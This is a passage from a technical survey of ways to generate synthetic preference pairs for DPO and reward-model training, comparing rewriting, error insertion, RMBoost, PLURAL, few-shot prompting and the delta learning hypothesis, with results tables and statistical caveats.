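The fairest comparison for SynPO is with the model that judges its own responses, because that method also started from the GPT-4 Turbo answers and used another 16,000 GPT-4 Turbo examples of judging. SynPO still scored seven or eight points higher. Its advantage over picking the best and worst of five samples is harder to interpret, because the sampling method didn't use GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

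It isn't clear how much of SynPO's success comes from rewriting. Llama scored 11.6% when trained on pairs that matched GPT-4 Turbo's original answers with the starting model's, well below the 20.1% from supervised training on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers. As in the CLAIR experiment, pairing a response with an unrelated strong answer worked poorly. But the first round of SynPO did no better, at 10.6%. In a separate single-round test on 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, SynPO scored 23.8% and the sampling method 7.8%. That favours rewriting, but SynPO's single round scored more than twice as high there as its first round did in the main experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

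Results also varied by model. After four rounds, Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, rose from 51.9% to 55.7%, while Mistral's fell from 34.7% to 31.1%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's pairs being filtered by a scoring model with only 0.4 billion parameters, which let more wrong answers through.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that good chosen responses matter most, based partly on an experiment in which worse rejected responses had no consistent effect on the trained model. A model that revises responses well is therefore most useful where good answers are lacking. A developer who already has good answers can create the rejected responses by degrading copies of them.

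### Damaging a good answer

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta created preference pairs to train Llama 3 to answer questions about images. Meta already had conversations about images for supervised training. It gave their text to a language model and prompted it to introduce "subtle but meaningful errors", such as a different object, a changed attribute or a mistake in a calculation. The original answer became the chosen response and the edited one the rejected response.

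The editing model never saw the images and did not need to, because changing "red" to "blue" in a correct description of a red car makes it wrong. Both versions read equally well, so a model can tell which is better only by using the image. Meta's developers used a similar technique for their reward model, changing numbers or words that appeared in the image so that the model would base its score on the image.

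It is unknown how much these inserted errors helped. The model trained with DPO beat its starting point in human evaluations in every round, but its training data also included human comparisons and the model's own answers that a selection step had not chosen. Meta's developers added those unchosen answers to get rejected responses that were more on-policy, which suggests they thought the edited answers were less like their model's real mistakes.

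More recent work on vision models uses the model's own mistakes. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), the model to be trained writes several candidate responses to the same image and question, cued by a description of something visible in the image. A judge then picks one response that the image supports and one that mentions things that aren't in it. The resulting errors are ones the model actually makes, but this method can't control them exactly and again needs a judge.

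### Writing the second answer to order

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) can make the second response either better or worse than the first. A generator writes an ordinary response, and the program then decides whether the second should be better or worse. The generator writes the second response from a prompt that includes the first and lists the aspects of quality that matter for the task. For questions about Wikipedia passages, these are relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. The generator selects a few of these aspects and makes the new response better or worse on them. A judge can then check the pair, and the program discards it if the judge's label differs from the intended one.

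The method was for training reward models, not for DPO. Shen and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, to write pairs for three tasks, and measured how often the resulting reward models picked the better response in test pairs. These are the results for one of their four reward models, Gemini-Nano-1, when they added synthetic pairs to existing ones:

| Pairs added to the existing data | Question answering | General prompts | Summaries |
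|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Two ordinary responses with a judge's label | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Contrasting prompts (RLCD) | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| RMBoost without named aspects | 63.7% | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| RMBoost, damaging an existing good answer | 68.8% | 89.5% | 79.3% |

Without the named aspects, RMBoost did slightly worse than RLCD on all three tasks, so letting the generator see the first response gave no advantage by itself. The list of aspects doesn't fully explain RMBoost's gain over RLCD either, because the RLCD prompts for question answering named the same aspects. The gain seems to come from both showing the generator the first response and telling it what to change, though this ablation covers only one reward model.

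Across four reward models and three tasks, adding RMBoost pairs to existing data gave better results than adding RLCD pairs in 11 of 12 cases and equal results in the other, though many of the margins were below one point. When Shen and colleagues trained on synthetic pairs alone, RMBoost did better in seven cases, worse in four and the same in one. This gives little reason to prefer RMBoost when there is no existing preference data, especially since it used about 30% more tokens than RLCD.

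The last row of the table partly fills the gap left by Llama 3. In the variant it reports, the chosen response was an existing good answer, and the generator wrote a worse one from it. This variant beat the standard version on two tasks and lost slightly on the third. Damaging known good answers can therefore produce useful pairs for a reward model, at least when the generator changes named aspects of quality. The result doesn't transfer directly to DPO, because DPO changes the probability of the damaged text itself.

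Shen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for changing only one of the responses. They compare how likely a pair is under the synthetic method with how likely it is when both responses come from the ordinary prompt. Leaving out terms for the label, the ratios are

$$\beta_{\text{RLCD}} = \frac{P(y_1\mid x, I_+)\,P(y_2\mid x, I_-)}{P(y_1\mid x)\,P(y_2\mid x)}, \qquad \beta_{\text{RMBoost}} = \frac{P(y_2\mid x, y_1, l, I)}{P(y_2\mid x)}$$

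Here $I_+$ and $I_-$ are the contrasting instructions, $l$ is the preset label and $I$ is the instruction for the second response. These ratios are unrelated to the $\beta$ in the DPO loss. A ratio of 1 means the method produces the pair as often as ordinary sampling would, so training on it introduces no distortion. RLCD shifts both responses away from ordinary ones, while RMBoost shifts only the second. In the experiments, the typical ratio for RMBoost was closer to 1 than that for RLCD.

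The same formula shows the problem with copying. A near-copy of $y_1$ is quite likely when the generator has just read $y_1$ but extremely unlikely when it has seen only the prompt, so the ratio is enormous. By this measure, the best second response is one the model might have written from the prompt alone, which conflicts with CLAIR's aim of changing as little as possible.

RMBoost's labels were also less certain than might be expected when responses are written to fit a label. The judge disagreed with the intended label on about 25% of RMBoost pairs and fewer than 5% of RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues think this is because RLCD changes only one aspect at a time, but their RLCD prompts for question answering list several. Small changes may also be harder for a judge to rate. Keeping the disputed pairs lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 on general prompts, and made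 no difference on summaries. If most of the disputed pairs' intended labels had been wrong, accuracy would probably have dropped more.

### Both answers in one call

Writing both answers in one call is attractive for pairs about values, like those in *PLURAL*. The chosen response is the one a particular person would agree with, and the rejected response has to be a good argument for a different view. Separate calls might produce answers about different aspects of the problem, which would obscure the disagreement.

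The researchers selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in a large international survey. They sorted the survey questions into 41 groups about how people ought to live or behave. For each person and group, a language model received the person's answers and details such as age, sex and education. In one call, it wrote five triplets, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The researchers prompted the model to take sides, but also to give a strong argument for the dispreferred view. The program picked a generator at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, and sampled at temperature 1.

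One question comes from a factory worker whose colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against joining and recommends reporting the danger through official channels, while the other argues that the workers should stand together. Both answers are reasonable, and the label depends entirely on the values of the survey respondent, a Brazilian woman in her fifties.

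The answers from this first call were shorter and blunter than a normal assistant's, which the researchers suspect was due to the heavily constrained prompt. They therefore added a second stage, in which a model receives the question and one of the two short answers, and is told to develop that answer into a convincing reply without changing its position. Each answer gets its own call, which does not include the other answer.

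Splitting the work this way combines the advantages of both approaches. The single call sets up a clear disagreement about the same situation, and the separate expansions reduce the risk that one answer copies the other's wording. Since both sides get the same expansion prompt, neither answer has to be written badly on purpose. But the expansion step doesn't control length or style, and in both of the full examples published, the preferred answer is noticeably longer. Two examples can't show whether this holds across the dataset, so a developer copying the method should check whether length predicts the label.

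The second stage also adds back many of the calls that single-call generation saves. Five triplets take one call to create and ten more to expand, or 2.2 calls per triplet, compared with two for RLCD when the prompts already exist. PLURAL's main benefit is a question and pair of positions that match, rather than fewer calls.

The labels seem reliable. The researchers read 50 random triplets and found 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. The sample is small and they were checking their own data, but the result is more encouraging than the 54% to 74% agreement between RLCD's labels and a reward model. The task is also easier in one respect, because a generator can distinguish opposing positions more easily than small differences in quality.

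To test the data, the researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of five countries, with about 18,000 triplets per country. They compared the models' answers to everyday dilemmas with national scores from a different survey, which covers nine dimensions of culture on a scale from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average error for every country. The smallest reduction was 15.7%, for Japan, and the largest was 27.7%, for India, where the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943 points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Brazilian version scored 63.7%, against 63.2% before training, so learning the new values did not reduce its general ability.

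Human evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers from the trained and original models and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answer with an estimated probability of 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. These figures probably overstate the everyday difference, because the researchers selected dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most.

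None of this shows that single-call generation is better than separate calls. In the most informative comparison, the researchers ran the same two-stage method on survey answers and on invented Indian personas, then trained on about 5,000 triplets of each kind. Training on the survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the personas. Real survey data clearly helped, but both datasets came from the same kind of call, so the comparison doesn't test the call structure. The researchers also did not train on the short answers from the first stage, so the effect of expanding them is unknown.

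DPO also removed much of the variety in the data. The differences among the five national models were only 18% as large as those among the countries. With supervised training on the preferred answers, they were 23% as large after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the training method caused at least part of the loss. Even when a generator writes sharply opposed answers, the trained models may not end up equally far apart.

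### Does it matter which answer comes first?

PLURAL prompts for the preferred answer before the dispreferred one. A language model writes from left to right, so it can base the dispreferred answer on the preferred one, but not the reverse. Switching the order would let the model write a weak answer and then improve on it, as CLAIR does in two calls.

Each order has a plausible advantage. If the generator writes the good answer first, it can aim for the best response it can write, but the bad answer may become a damaged copy or a caricature. If it writes the bad answer first, it has definite faults to correct, but it may correct only those and leave the rest mediocre. It may also use the chosen response to rebut the bad answer, which the user will never see. CLAIR guards against this by instructing the model not to mention the revision.

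A fixed order can also create spurious features. For example, if a generator's second answer tends to be shorter, always generating the rejected answer second makes length predict the label. Randomising the order would break that link, provided the program records which answer is which. If the required output format lists the fields in a set order, the developer needs two versions of it, one for each order.

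No published experiment seems to have varied the order within a single call while keeping everything else the same. RMBoost comes closest, since its second response can be either better or worse than the first, but Shen and colleagues do not report separate results for the two directions. Comparing CLAIR with Llama 3's inserted errors would not isolate the effect of order, because the tasks, models and training data all differ. The order may also matter less for generators that reason before answering, because they can plan both responses before writing either. Until someone runs the test, randomising the order is an easy precaution.

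## Do examples in the prompt give better pairs than instructions alone?

The prompt has to specify how good the chosen response should be and how bad the rejected one should be, whichever comes first. An instruction such as "write a clearly worse answer" leaves most of this unspecified. Asked about the dense loaf, a generator could write something rude, something false, or something polite and useless, and DPO would train the model away from a different fault each time.

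A demonstration can convey all of this at once. Including the dense-loaf triplet in the prompt shows the model that the rejected response should be fluent, contain nothing false and be nearly as long as the chosen one, and that its fault should be that nobody could act on it. An instruction covering the same points would take a paragraph, and the developer might not think to mention length.

Examples also show the generator what kind of text to write. When Bai and colleagues prompted a model to criticize its own answer and then revise it, it sometimes wrote a criticism where a revision belonged, or the reverse, so they added examples of both to the prompt, all in the same format.

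The drawback of examples is that they don't show which of their features matter. Given the dense-loaf triplet, a generator might write more pairs about cooking, or end every rejected response with a line of encouragement. It might also repeat any mistakes in the example. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) warn of "lexical anchoring", where the generator stays close to the wording of its examples and the data becomes less varied. Examples also make every call longer and more expensive.

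### A direct comparison from a course project

Only one direct comparison on preference pairs seems to exist. Younger, Quiros-Bloch and Santana (2025), in *Distilling Reasoning Into Conversational Models Using Generated Data*, a Stanford course project, trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters. They first gave it supervised training on about 100,000 conversations and then applied DPO. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the synthetic pairs by single-call generation, with the chosen response first. These were the two prompts:

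| | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | Helpful, correct and safe; clearly answers the prompt | The same, and follows the instructions |
| Rejected response | Clearly worse: incomplete, shallow or factually mistaken | Clearly worse: incomplete, a mere continuation of the prompt, or factually mistaken |
| Length | Not mentioned | Both answers should be verbose |
| Examples | None | Two chosen and two rejected responses, without the prompts they answer |
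| Output | A JSON object with two named fields | The same |
| Where the users' prompts came from | An existing set, limited to prompts the small model had answered badly | GPT-4o, which wrote new ones after seeing several such prompts |
| Pairs produced | 2,000 | 10,000 |

A large reward model scored each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer scored higher than the answer from the model with supervised training only.

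| Training | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | −27.9 |
| DPO without synthetic pairs | 0.60 | −25.3 |
| DPO with zero-shot pairs | 0.56 | −27.1 |
| DPO with few-shot pairs | 0.53 | −27.6 |

At face value, the few-shot pairs were slightly worse than the zero-shot pairs, and both were worse than no synthetic pairs. The run without synthetic data used pairs from UltraFeedback. Younger and colleagues describe its labels as human, but GPT-4 supplied them, so this isn't a comparison of human and synthetic judgment.

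The difference between 0.56 and 0.53 is also small enough to be chance. If the test prompts are treated as independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times 0.44}{2000}+\frac{0.53\times 0.47}{2000}}\approx 0.016$$

The gap of 0.03 is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Because both win rates are rounded to two decimals, the unrounded gap could be from about 1.3 to 2.5 standard errors. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would be more precise, but it requires the individual scores.

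This calculation covers only the variation from the choice of test prompts, and the variation from training seems to have been far larger. Younger and colleagues got a win rate of 10% on their first attempt at DPO without synthetic pairs and 60% on their second, and they don't explain what changed. A three-point gap between single runs is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

Even a larger gap wouldn't show that the examples caused it, because the few-shot set was also five times as big, used different instructions, and had prompts invented by GPT-4o. Younger and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since GPT-4o wrote each prompt and its pair independently of the others and could easily produce near-duplicates. They suggest drawing different examples from human data for each pair. If they are right about the cause, the invented prompts may have hurt the results more than the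 examples did.

The examples were also poorly chosen. In one, the user wants help planning a vacation, and both responses ask for details such as the destination and budget. The chosen response uses 73 words and a bulleted list, while the rejected one uses 29 words and no list. The instruction calls for a "clearly worse" reply, but the rejected response is reasonable. The most obvious differences are length and bullet points, which are spurious features a generator might copy.

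Other details are inconsistent. The number of UltraFeedback pairs is 60,000 in one place and about 20,000 in another, and the generator is sometimes GPT-4o and sometimes GPT-4o mini. The description of the few-shot prompt mentions four examples with their prompts, but the printed version has two examples without prompts. It is also unclear whether the synthetic pairs were added to the UltraFeedback pairs or used alone. The text reports that the few-shot pairs improved the win rate, with "FILL IN NUMBERS" in place of the figure, but the results table shows a fall.

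Some of the trained models' answers were nonsense. Asked how museums use augmented reality, one model replied with two more questions on the topic. It continued the prompt instead of answering it, which is one of the faults that the few-shot instructions list for rejected responses. Listing a fault in those instructions didn't guarantee that the trained model would avoid it.

### When the examples decide the label

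In their method, ALMoST, Kim and colleagues ranked responses partly by the examples in the prompts that produced them. They used five set-ups, all with LLaMA base models. To check the ranking, they had GPT-4 compare each set-up's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, another small assistant, on 80 questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which gave 160 comparisons per set-up.

| Assumed rank | Model size | Examples in the prompt | Wins out of 160 |
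|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30B | 3, specially written | 77 |
| 2 | 30B | 5, standard | 39 |
| 3 | 13B | 3, standard | 17 |
| 4 | 7B | 3, standard | 12 |
| 5 | 7B | 1, standard | 12 |

The order held except at the bottom, where responses written with three examples won no more often than those written with one. With five standard examples, the 7B model had only 15 wins. A label based only on the number of examples was therefore close to random.

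The quality of the examples mattered much more. With the three specially written examples, the 7B model won 52 comparisons, more than the 30B model won with five standard ones. The special examples were conversations with longer, carefully formatted answers. In one, the user asks whether it is important to salt pasta water, and the assistant gives a numbered list of reasons, but the fourth item is a rule for how much salt to add. GPT-4 will probably rate a model that copies this style highly, but the model may also learn to pad its lists.

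The special examples also produced a better trained model, though Kim and colleagues tested this with supervised training, not preference pairs. A 7B model beat Alpaca in 40% of comparisons when trained on conversations generated with the special examples, compared with 15% when trained on those generated with the standard examples.

The evidence on pairs is less encouraging. A reward model trained on the final ALMoST pairs agreed with human choices about helpfulness 65.2% of the time. Without the filter for length and stock phrases, agreement fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% achieved by always choosing the longer response.

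ALMoST also had no zero-shot set-up, so it can't show whether a few good examples are better than none. Examples probably help a base model, which can learn the role of an assistant from sample conversations. GPT-4o has already been trained to answer questions, so it has less to gain from them.

*G-Zero* (2026) uses the same idea with hints instead of examples. A model answers a question once with a hint and once without, and the assisted answer becomes the chosen response. DPO then trains the model to answer as though it had the hint. A developer could do the same with examples by pairing a few-shot answer with a zero-shot answer from the same model. The trained model would learn whatever changes the examples caused, including unintended ones.

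### Examples for a judge

There is more research on giving examples to judges, but judging is a different task. Examples in a judge's prompt can affect the judge's standards but not the wording of the pair.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) measured how often PaLM 2 Large's choices matched human preferences when its prompt contained different numbers of solved comparisons. Adding two examples to a simple instruction raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%. Agreement fell from 76.1% to 75.7% on summaries and from 67.8% to 66.8% on helpfulness. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons and has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the two small declines could be due to chance.

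With a more detailed instruction, adding eight examples lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. All the prompts fit within the model's input limit, so lost text can't explain the drop. To check whether they had picked bad examples, Lee and colleagues tried ten random ones on the summary task, one at a time, and the best only matched the score without examples. They suggest that the judge could already do the task and that the examples distracted it.

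Even the gain on harmlessness depended on the rest of the prompt. When the judge had a detailed instruction and explained its reasoning before choosing, agreement on harmlessness was 70.1% with no examples and 69.2% with two.

Yang and colleagues tested how giving a judge examples affects the preference model trained on its labels. They kept every prompt in their main RLCD experiments zero-shot so that examples could not influence the results. In a separate test on harmlessness, they gave the judge the solved comparisons that Bai and colleagues had published. With a 30B judge, the resulting preference model agreed with people 57.0% of the time, up from 45.7% without examples. With a 7B judge, agreement rose from 35.6% to 40.6%, still below chance.

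Although the 30B judge's labels were more accurate, the model trained on them learned to give nearly the same reply to everything. When a user mentioned that they had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the model apologized, wrote that it wasn't sure how to help, and offered to ask some questions. It gave almost the same reply to a user who wanted bolt cutters to break into a storage shed. GPT-4 judged it less harmful than the RLCD model in 57.9% of comparisons but less helpful in 56.9%. According to Yang and colleagues, models trained with zero-shot labels did not collapse like this.

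They suspect the borrowed examples were the cause, because those examples covered only harmlessness while several of the instructions also mentioned helpfulness. They didn't test this by changing the examples, but the explanation is plausible. The same could happen with a generator. If every demonstration contrasts a safe answer with a dangerous one, the generator may give less weight to an instruction that also requires a useful answer.

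### Better-controlled tests on classification data

Researchers have compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts more carefully on synthetic data for classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. Each synthetic text has a single label, such as "positive review", and no second response to contrast with it, so the results apply to preference pairs only by analogy.

Cegin and colleagues generated texts in 11 languages, most of which have relatively little training data. Their zero-shot prompt named the label and the language, and their few-shot prompt added five matching examples. They then trained a classifier on each set of texts and tested it on human-written text. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the 11 languages. F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and is shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

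| Generator | Topics, zero-shot | Topics, few-shot | Sentiment, zero-shot | Sentiment, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.0 | 69.7 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60.1 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.8 | 72.3 | 75.1 | 72.1 |

Examples helped all four generators by six to eleven points on topics and slightly hurt all four on sentiment. The topic prompt called for a "long wiki-style sentence", which is vaguer than a request for a positive review, so the examples may have helped by showing what such sentences look like.

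The effect of examples varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. With Llama 3.1 8B, examples raised the sentiment score in Amharic from 53.7 to 76.5. With Llama 3.1 70B, they lowered it in German from 68.9 to 56.4. A developer who tested only one language could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025), got a different result on sentiment. It compared examples with descriptions of each label, which a language model wrote after reading ten English texts with that label. Averaged over 11 languages, ten examples in the target language beat the description by 4.4 points on sentiment, 2.5 on topics and 2.7 on recognizing what a user wants from a virtual assistant. The studies used different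 languages, different numbers of examples and different prompts without examples, so it is hard to say why their sentiment results differ.

The English results from Anikina and colleagues come closest to showing whether descriptions can replace examples, since both came from English texts. The description did slightly better on user requests (92.4 against 90.5), but the examples did better on topics (78.6 against 72.9). So a good description can sometimes replace ten examples, but not reliably. Using both gave the best average result on user requests (87.2, compared with 85.3 for examples alone) but made no real difference on the other two tasks.

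The results for examples are better in these experiments than in the Stanford project, but the setup also made it easier for examples to help. The examples and the test texts came from the same datasets, so a generator that copied the style of its examples was also copying the style of the test. Preference pairs have no test style to match, and if a generator copies the style of its examples into every chosen response, the trained model may simply learn that style.

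### What a fair test would look like

No published study seems to have tested zero-shot against few-shot prompts on preference pairs with everything else held constant. It wouldn't be difficult to design. One generator would write pairs for the same 10,000 user prompts under every condition, with the same temperature and the same basic instructions:

1. The basic instructions alone.
2. The basic instructions plus a written description of the gap, the kind of flaw and the format that the examples show.
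3. The basic instructions plus four complete triplets.

The second condition is needed because examples add information as well as showing it in a particular form. If the description works as well as the triplets, the developer only needed to write better instructions. The third condition needs several sets of triplets, perhaps five, because any one set could be unusually good or bad. Each set should stay fixed for its whole dataset, since rotating examples to increase variety is a separate question. In at least one set, the chosen and rejected responses should be equally long, and in another the chosen responses should be twice as long as the rejected ones. Comparing the lengths of the generated pairs would then show how closely the generator copies the length differences in its examples.

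If some outputs are unreadable, the researchers should train only on prompts for which every condition produced a usable pair, so that the datasets don't differ in size and difficulty. The researchers should report the unreadable outputs separately, because examples may help a generator keep to a format even when they don't improve the responses. Before training, people should also compare the responses in a sample of pairs from each condition, without seeing the labels, to find out whether examples make the labels more accurate or only make the responses look different.

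The Stanford results suggest that researchers would need about 4,300 test prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in win rate, again treating the prompts as independent. They would also need to repeat the training. Suppose that win rates vary with a standard deviation of two points when the same model trains on the same pairs with different random seeds. A comparison of single runs then has a standard error of 2.8 points from training alone, nearly as large as the difference being tested. Averaging ten runs per dataset reduces this to 0.9 points. Anikina and colleagues trained ten classifiers on each dataset and included human-written data of the same size as a reference. A test on preference pairs should likewise include human-labelled pairs as a reference.

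With five sets of examples, the three conditions produce seven datasets. The human pairs add an eighth, so the whole test takes 80 training runs. Many university groups could do that many runs with a model of half a billion parameters. The generator should be a current model, because the generators in all these comparisons date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may need examples less.

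## How should the chosen and rejected responses differ?

Developers can use instructions or examples to show a generator how much worse to make the rejected response, but they still have to decide how large the gap should be. The rejected answer about the dense loaf could be slightly less specific than the chosen one, or it could be useless.

A wide quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses makes the label more likely to be correct. In the normal model of label errors for contrasting prompts, a difference of three standard deviations in average quality leaves fewer than 2% of labels wrong. But a useless answer usually differs from a good one in other ways too. It may be shorter, lack a list or open with a pleasantry. These are spurious features, which predict the label without making the response better. DPO trains the model to tell the two responses apart, and the easiest difference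 to learn may have nothing to do with quality. A narrow gap can teach a finer distinction, but more of the labels will be wrong.

Even a small difference between the chosen and rejected responses can have a large effect if it points the same way in every pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model went from 5.9 headings per answer before training to 81.1 afterwards, turning nearly every word into a heading. When trained with the labels swapped, it wrote 1.1 headings per answer, and when both responses in each pair had three headings, it wrote 6.1.

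### When a feature gives the label away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature can predict the label. They assume that one fixed generator writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, independently of each other. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Now imagine a classifier that sees only this feature. It picks the response with bullet points, and if both or neither have them, it tosses a coin. Its accuracy is

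$$\text{Acc}_f = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has bullet points, and the bracket covers ties. If bullet points are more common in rejected responses, the classifier can pick the response without them instead, so in general the accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$.

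Suppose that 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain bullet points. Then only the chosen response has them in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7), only the rejected one has them in 3% (0.1 × 0.3), and the other 34% are ties. The classifier is right on the 63% and on half of the ties, so its accuracy is 80%.

This can make bullet points predict the label better than quality does. In the normal model, the average quality of chosen and rejected responses has to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations for the better response to be the chosen one in 80% of pairs. RLCD's labels were correct less often than that, at least when a reward model judged them.

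Adding more pairs doesn't help, because it doesn't change the two shares. Balancing a feature over the whole dataset isn't enough either. Suppose the generator of the chosen responses uses numbered lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, while the other generator does the reverse. With equal numbers of both subjects, lists are equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Within each subject, though, whether a response uses a list still predicts its label 80% of the time, and the trained model can identify the subject from the prompt.

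The independence assumption fails when a generator has one response in its context while writing the other, as in rewriting and single-call generation. The formula still holds for a feature that is either present or absent. The accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature and the share in which only the rejected one does, and that difference is $p_c - p_r$ even without independence. Rewriting changes $p_c$ and $p_r$ themselves, and a minimal revision that keeps the original's bullet points brings them close together.

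For features that vary by degree, such as length, independence does matter. Suppose chosen responses are 10 words longer on average and lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 words. If the two lengths are independent, the chosen response is longer in only about 54% of pairs. If every chosen response is a revision that adds exactly 10 words, it is longer in every pair. The bold headings were like these revisions, since the chosen response always had exactly one more than the rejected response.

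Curci and colleagues varied the models and not the prompts, but we can infer that the same reasoning applies to two fixed contrasting prompts, since these are also two fixed generators. A model told to be helpful and the same model told to be unhelpful will have somewhat different habits, and these differences will correlate with the label throughout the dataset. Drawing from sixteen phrase pairs, as RLCD does for harmlessness, doesn't solve this if the positive phrases encourage a common habit, because the formula then applies to the average shares. Using one model for both sides and matching the wording of the two prompts should each keep many habits equal.

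The shortcuts can be large in real data. Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2, a family of open models, and had pairs of models write new responses. The larger model in each pair always wrote the chosen response.

| Source of the responses | Share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|
| Original dataset: many models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% |
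| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% |

Formatting can distinguish chosen from rejected responses even when their lengths look harmless, as they do for the OLMo pair. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven formatting features, excluding length, of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It scored a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

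### A better chosen response or a wider gap?

Geng and colleagues argue that the difference between the responses matters more than how good the chosen one is. According to their delta learning hypothesis, training on a pair can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one. Supervised training on the chosen response wouldn't help in that case, since the model would be imitating responses no better than its own.

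One experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised training. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones, without using a judge to compare them. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model scored only 57.5. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels based on model size, and replacing those labels with GPT-4o's own did not improve the average.

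The researchers then built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in score between the paired responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that even the rejected responses in these pairings were much better than the trained model's own, so DPO was teaching it to avoid good answers.

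They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Moving a student towards the better of two teachers and away from the worse one pushes it in the right direction, even when both teachers are weaker than the student. The teachers' errors also push it in wrong directions, but with many dimensions these rarely reinforce the student's own errors. Curci and colleagues object that a habit such as giving longer answers appears throughout the data, unlike these occasional errors.

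The Olmo 3 developers followed this recipe with a very wide gap between the models, pairing responses from a 32B model with responses from a 0.6B one. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO raised the 32B reasoning model's score from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. But the model's score fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. These before-and-after scores don't show whether other pairs would have worked better. Curci and colleagues report that the developers treated judged pairs as a complement to this recipe.

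*What Matters in Data for DPO?* starts from the same model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses a reward model to sort existing responses by quality, then varies the quality of the chosen response and the quality gap between it and the rejected one. The table shows the effect on AlpacaEval 2.0's length-corrected win rate, in percentage points.

| Change to the pairs | Effect on win rate |
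|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, gap about the same | +7.1 to +8.7 |
| Wider gap, chosen responses of roughly similar quality | +3.0 to +4.6 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen responses | +0.8 to +1.4 |

The last row best isolates the effect of the gap, because the second row's chosen responses also improved a little. Khaki and colleagues' results agree, since pairing their best sample with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

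These findings are hard to reconcile with the success of the 3B model's responses. AlpacaEval's bias toward a certain style of answer doesn't explain the conflict, because the weak Qwen pairs also did well there. They brought Tülu to 36.1%, almost the same as the 36.5% from the best data in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Geng and colleagues used more than six times as many prompts, which may have made up for weaker responses. They also found that the quality of the chosen response matters to some extent, since pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, both much weaker than Tülu, helped less than the gap between the two responses would predict.

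The mathematics in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain why a weak chosen response can still be useful. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

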